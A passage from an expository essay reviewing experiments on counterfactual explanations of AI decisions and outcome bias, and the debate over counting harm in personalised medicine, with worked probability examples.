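Their own experiment used an imaginary app, SafeLimit, that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving from their weight, sex, drinks, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. The researchers divided 127 people into three groups. In a training phase, each person guessed the app's verdict for 40 drinkers and then saw the right answer with one of three kinds of message. In a test phase, they judged 40 new drinkers without feedback. The table gives accuracy over both phases,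 and ratings on scales up to 40.

| Message | Example | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who got counterfactual explanations were right slightly more often than people who saw only the verdict, by about two answers in every 40. The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was small enough to be chance. People liked counterfactual explanations more than causal ones and trusted the app more when they got them, but neither rating was reliably higher than for the verdict alone. The most notable rating was how little people liked the causal explanations, which contained nothing they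 couldn't already see in the drinker's details.

Whichever message people got, practice helped them judge the effects of sex and a full stomach, which each had two possible values, but not the effects of weight, drinks or drinking time. The result is awkward for counterfactual explanations, because many, including Kate's, are about amounts.

According to Byrne, later research has followed the same pattern. People rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than matching causal ones, but both kinds improve their predictions of a program's decisions about equally. One series of experiments used SafeLimit and an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In the first, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the verdict in 16 new cases. They preferred the counterfactual explanations, but these did not make their predictions more accurate. Familiarity mattered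 more. People correctly predicted 66% of the alcohol verdicts and 56% of the chemical ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that each new case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the correct verdict more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but counterfactual explanations did better in eight of the 16 cases and causal ones in six. Counterfactual explanations worked better in cases under the limit, and causal explanations in cases over it. In both situations, the better explanation mentioned the bad result, so people may have been helped by the warning rather than by the counterfactual wording.

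In the last two experiments, the apps gave the wrong verdict every time, and neither kind of explanation helped. People agreed with the wrong verdicts about alcohol only 42% or 43% of the time, presumably because they relied on what they already knew. They had no prior knowledge of the invented chemicals, and agreed with the wrong verdicts about them about 50% of the time.

### "Would have" or "will"?

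*Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022) compared explanations of how a result could have been different in the past with explanations of how it could be different in the future. One experiment used an imaginary farming app that predicted grass growth on dairy farms. The other had the same structure but was set on an alien planet, where prior knowledge was of no use. The 243 participants had two kinds of task: working out the app's predicted result from the causes, and working out a cause from the result, which is called diagnosis.

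People were more accurate at diagnosis than at prediction, and the two kinds of explanation helped equally with both tasks. Equal benefit is expected if the app followed a fixed rule, because "if there had been more rain, the grass would have grown well" and "if there is more rain, the grass will grow well" then contain the same information about the app. Similarly, the predictive and counterfactual answers to Kate's question were the same. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases like Ann's, where chance or hidden factors make the two answers differ.

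### Taking a model's correlations for causes

An explanation can be true of a program and still mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with a story about a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary, and asked about nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, might well raise a salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant.

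The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group answered without hearing about any AI system. Another learned that an AI system had used the nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which people with each factor tend to earn more, and whether Tom should acquire it to try to get a raise.

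The explanations made people more willing to recommend these changes to Tom, even though people's views about which factors go with a high salary did not change. This suggests that people took the program's use of a factor as a sign that changing it would work. The effect was clearest for factors that people would not normally think of as causes. The explanations made no reliable difference for a degree or for the sector Tom worked in, perhaps because people already recommended these strongly.

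The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but warned half of each group that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it. Warned people who got explanations were also told that the explanations were only about correlations. With the warning, the group that got explanations was no more willing to recommend the changes than the groups that got only the prediction.

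The effect in the first experiment was small, and both experiments used invented explanations about a single topic. Participants also saw the warning again before answering the questions about each factor, and a bank's customer is likely to get fewer reminders. In the second experiment, people who knew about the AI's prediction but saw no explanation still recommended the changes more than people who had heard nothing about an AI. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and it would lead Kate to treat the bank's formula as advice on managing her money.

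### Explanations that change people's minds

The newest experiments Byrne reports test whether counterfactual explanations persuade people to abandon their own choice. They use a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option.

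When an AI system recommended the opposite of what people had chosen, only about a fifth to a quarter of them switched, compared with about half when a human expert made the recommendation. Between a third and nearly half switched when the AI system added that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse under the programme it had not recommended. A causal explanation, that in previous cases the outcome was good because of the recommended programme, did not have this effect.

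Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the people who switched did not choose better or worse. The experiments therefore measure persuasion. This calls for caution, because participants could not check the claim about previous cases, and a system with poor evidence could make the same claim.

### How a clinician's review differs

*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives the example of a physician who wonders whether a patient would have survived without treatment. She has to keep both the real and imagined cases in mind and carry the patient's circumstances over to the imagined one, without letting the actual outcome sway her.

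Laboratory tasks make most of this reasoning easier. The players' audience could watch the door on the other path, but Alice cannot see how John's illness would have responded to therapy B. The mouse experiment hid some causes, but the students were told how the hormones were connected and could look up the information at any time. No participant in these experiments had to recognise that the evidence supports only a range, as it does in John's case, so the results do not show whether a doctor would settle on one number too soon.

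Alice is also judging herself, whereas the participants judged billiard balls, mice and strangers, or only imagined deciding whether to drive. Byrne notes that people use counterfactuals to excuse their mistakes and justify their decisions, as well as to learn from them. A doctor with a reputation to protect may have stronger reasons to make excuses or justify a decision than somebody paid a few pounds for an online experiment.

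The explanations differ too. SafeLimit's users learned about one detail of one drinker at a time and saw between 16 and 40 examples. In the depression study, a therapist would get one explanation for one patient, and it might change several sessions at once.

Testing explanations with clinicians would also need a different measure of success. The researchers could mark each answer about SafeLimit right or wrong because it follows a known formula, but they couldn't mark answers about John this way because nobody knows what would have happened to him.

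## Whether what would have happened should change the next decision

After a bad result, a clinician may want to know whether the treatment caused it and whether giving it was a mistake. The eye patient's treatment blinded her, but her doctor was still right to give it, because 99 in 100 patients go blind without it. If he had forgotten to treat her, she would have kept her sight, but forgetting would still have been a mistake.

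We should use everything we know about her case, including the result, to find out whether the treatment blinded her, but we should judge the doctor only by the probabilities he had when he made the choice.

### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore the result when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings were 0.70 points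 higher after a success.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four believed they had ignored it, but their ratings were 0.29 to 1.43 points higher after successes.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. To rule this out, the researchers ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Knowing the counterfactual result therefore affected their opinion of the choice, although he could not have known that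 result when he chose. Someone like Alice may make the same mistake when she reads a counterfactual explanation of her own decisions.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read about only one result. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.36 points (1.10 standard deviations) when the physician had made the decision and 0.86 points (0.77 standard deviations) when the patient had. Only 44 people said they should probably or definitely not take the result into account, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

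This is much stronger evidence than the original study of 20 students, though it covers only one medical case. Most people in the replication thought that results should count, so unlike the students, they were not failing by their own standards. Neither study included people who read no result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

Results can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a space-shuttle accident, for example, is a reasonable ground for suspecting bad decisions. Their experiments removed this justification by giving people all the information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey suggest that reviewers should sometimes reanalyse a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. They did not test whether people judge their own past decisions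 with the same bias.

### What one result says about the next choice

The result of a decision can change what is wise to do next, though not whether the decision was wise. Suppose the disease and the treatment affect one eye at a time, and the disease later reaches the patient's other eye. Her doctor now knows that she had the rare condition. If the condition is permanent and affects both eyes, treating the second eye would certainly blind it, while leaving it alone would preserve its sight. He should therefore withhold the treatment, although he was right to give it the first time. He should still treat the next patient, because he has no reason to think that patient has the condition.

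Now suppose that the condition comes and goes, and 1% of patients have it on any given day. The second eye then has a 1% chance of going blind with treatment and a 99% chance without it, so he should treat it. In both versions, the answer to the counterfactual query is that the first eye would have kept its sight without treatment, but the right decision about the second eye is the opposite.

The doctor may not know whether the condition has persisted. Let r be the probability that it has, and suppose that otherwise the patient has the usual 1% chance of having the condition. The second eye goes blind with probability r + 0.01(1 − r) if treated and 0.99(1 − r) if left untreated, so treatment is better if r is below about 49%.

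Baron and Hershey tested whether people notice when a result is informative. They asked 111 members of a class on decision-making to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". The student put each card back and reshuffled, so a red card from the ordinary deck gave no information about the next draw. A red card from the mystery deck suggested that it contained many red cards. If every mix was equally likely at first, a red card raises the chance that the next card is red from 50% to 67%, and a black card lowers it to 33%.

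Someone who draws red from the mystery deck should therefore stay with it, and someone who draws black should switch. In the experiment, the other student always switched decks after the first draw. When the student started with the mystery deck and won both times, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. People thus had more confidence in the student when switching had been the worse choice.

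### Reviewing a course of therapy

The program that searched the depression records for better treatment sequences models a patient's luck in each session as independent of her luck in the others. If that is right, her earlier record cannot change the advice for her next session, which depends only on how severe her depression is now.

Her therapist can still learn from the review by asking, for each session, what the best choice was before anyone knew the result. Suppose he chose cognitive restructuring when her symptoms were severe, and records of other patients favoured behavioural activation at that level of severity. Then his choice was poor however the week went, and he can apply the lesson to his next patient. If behavioural activation comes out ahead only when the program takes the result into account, he may have chosen well and been unlucky. An analyst can distinguish the two cases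 by running the same model forwards from that session, without the result.

Whether Alice should change John's treatment depends on why it failed. Suppose she had given him therapy B, which helps 60% of patients, and he had not improved. If the failure was temporary bad luck, she should try B again, because therapy A helps only 30%. If instead the same 40% of patients never respond to B, repeating it is useless. A might then help John with a probability anywhere from 0 to 75%, depending on how many of the patients whom A helps are among those 40%. This counterfactual range matters for Alice's next decision because it shows how much switching could help.

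One failure is no evidence for either explanation, because under both of them B fails in 40% of patients. A second failure is evidence for a permanent cause, because it was certain if the cause is permanent and had a 40% probability if the first failure was bad luck. If she thought the two explanations equally likely before, she should now put the probability of a permanent cause at 1/1.4, or about 71%.

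Permanent differences between patients may also be smaller than they appear. Dawid and Senn describe a study in which volunteers took two formulations of a drug twice each, so researchers could estimate how well each person absorbed one relative to the other. The study found no evidence that this relative absorption differed between people, and the average over all the volunteers was a better guide than a person's own results. Drug absorption in healthy volunteers is very different from depressed patients' response to therapy, but the same kind of repeated data would help a therapist decide how much weight to give one patient's record.

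### A drug that saves some people and kills others

In these examples, looking back reveals something about the patient, which the doctor then uses to make an ordinary prediction. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that counterfactuals should have a larger role. They say a doctor choosing a treatment should consider how many similar patients it would save and how many it would kill, as well as the difference between the two.

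In a hypothetical randomised trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of people survive with the drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. The researchers then survey people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

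Of 100 men, 70 take the drug, and 49 of those survive. The trial shows that only 49 of the 100 would survive if all of them took it, so none of the 30 who avoid it would survive with it. But 21 of those 30 survive without it, so the drug would have killed them. Only those 21 would survive if nobody took the drug, so none of the takers would survive without it, and it saves all 49 who survive. The same reasoning shows that among 100 women the drug saves 28 and kills none.

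| Out of 100 people | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Survive either way | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 | 0 | 21 | 51 |
| Men | 49 | 21 | 0 | 30 |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has a difficult decision because the drug has a 21% chance of killing him. They add that researchers therefore have a reason to look for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from only those men, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

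### Why Dawid and Senn would give men the drug

Using the same figures, Dawid and Senn argue that a doctor who knows nothing else about a man should give him the drug, as with a woman, because it raises the chance of survival. They contrast this with a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean treating only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Men's 49% chance of benefit is less than three times their 21% chance of harm, so this doctor withholds the drug from them, and 21% survive. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could call that ethical.

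The factor of three is their illustration, adapted from an argument in which Mueller and Pearl used a factor of two. With the original factor, the doctor would treat the men, because 49 is more than 42.

Dawid and Senn also reject the assumption that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, which the figures of 49 and 21 depend on. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis patients, which had two parts with nearly identical designs. Both parts included the drug lumiracoxib, but the patients differed between the parts at the start, and so did the results for those who took it. The people in a trial and a market survey are likely to differ more.

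But in this example, a doctor can avoid the problem by asking the man whether he wants the drug. Every man who wants it would die without it, and every man who doesn't want it would die with it. Dawid and Senn would therefore treat only the men who want it, and 70% of all men would survive, the same share as with Mueller and Pearl's marker.

The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who don't want it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who do. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove more generally that whenever a trial and a survey together show that a treatment must kill somebody, the same data also show that it raises the death rate among people who want it or among people who don't. An analyst can therefore detect the same danger without using counterfactuals. The proof assumes, as Mueller and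 Pearl do, that the trial and the survey cover the same population.

### Is it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one?

A real disagreement remains if nobody can ask the man, for example because he is unconscious. Let S be the percentage of such men whom the drug saves and K the percentage it kills. Let w be the number of deaths a doctor could fail to prevent that would be as bad as one death caused by treatment. The doctor should treat if

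S − wK > 0.

The trial shows that S − K is 28, so this is the same as 28 − (w − 1)K > 0. If w is 1, K drops out and the doctor needs only the trial. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* identifies equal weights as one of the special cases in which trial data settle the choice. If w is greater than 1, the doctor also needs K, which the trial alone puts between 0 and 21. Even then, the trial is enough if w is below 2⅓, because treatment is better for every possible value of K.

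Dawid and Senn reject any w above 1, because they think the aim should be to maximise recoveries. They also doubt that K refers to anything real, since using it means assuming that each man's outcome under the treatment he doesn't get is already fixed. Mueller and Pearl deny that the recovery rates contain everything that matters to the person choosing.

In another of Mueller and Pearl's examples, 10% of people in a trial die with a drug and 10% die without it, and the drug also relieves pain for a while. The drug may have no effect on anybody's survival, or it may save 10% of people and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl expect a patient with mild pain to take it in the first case and to be scared away in the second. But his chance of death is 10% in both cases, with or without the drug. Refusing pain relief makes sense only if he thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying from the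 disease, a premise that Dawid and Senn deny.

Such a preference need not be inconsistent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* proves that people can care about the outcomes of options they did not choose and still satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, provided the axioms apply to complete descriptions of what happened and what would have happened. The standard rule, which considers only what happens, requires one more axiom: that the outcomes of the options not taken are irrelevant.

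In the paper's example, a judge must release an arrested person or impose cash bail. About 83% of people stay out of trouble until trial if released, and about 86% do with bail. If each person's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the arrests the court would cause, and release people even though slightly more of them would be arrested again.

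*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example in which putting extra weight on deaths caused by a decision leads to an absurd choice. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player in 6 cases out of 42 and kills him in 5. Someone who counts a death caused by the switch as twice as bad as a death the switch would have prevented would keep the more dangerous gun, since 6 − 2 × 5 is negative.

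Gelman and Mikhaeil compare this with two antidotes to a snakebite. One fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other in the 1/7 who have a different one. Switching antidotes would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived, because of a permanent trait. The spin of a gun's cylinder is passing chance, so who would die is not fixed in advance. They propose averaging over passing chance for each person before giving extra weight to harm. Switching guns then lowers every player's risk from 1/6 to 1/7 and harms no one, but switching antidotes still harms some people, so the extra weight still applies there. The same distinction between permanent and passing causes mattered for the patient's second eye.

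*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* objects that different ways of doing this averaging can lead to opposite recommendations, and that the resulting preferences can violate one of the axioms.

Doctors often choose treatments without using the extra weight. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* notes that a doctor can meet the standard of care with either of two treatments that have the same death rate, even though one may kill some patients who would have survived on the other. The paper also points out that nobody could check whether a policy based on w had worked, because we never learn which patients the treatment killed.

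For a patient who mainly wants to live, Dawid and Senn have the stronger case. If a man with no other information about himself refuses Mueller and Pearl's drug because it might kill him, he raises his chance of death from 51% to 79%. The case for giving extra weight to causing harm is better when officials impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, as with bail, but there it depends on a moral view that no trial or survey could establish.
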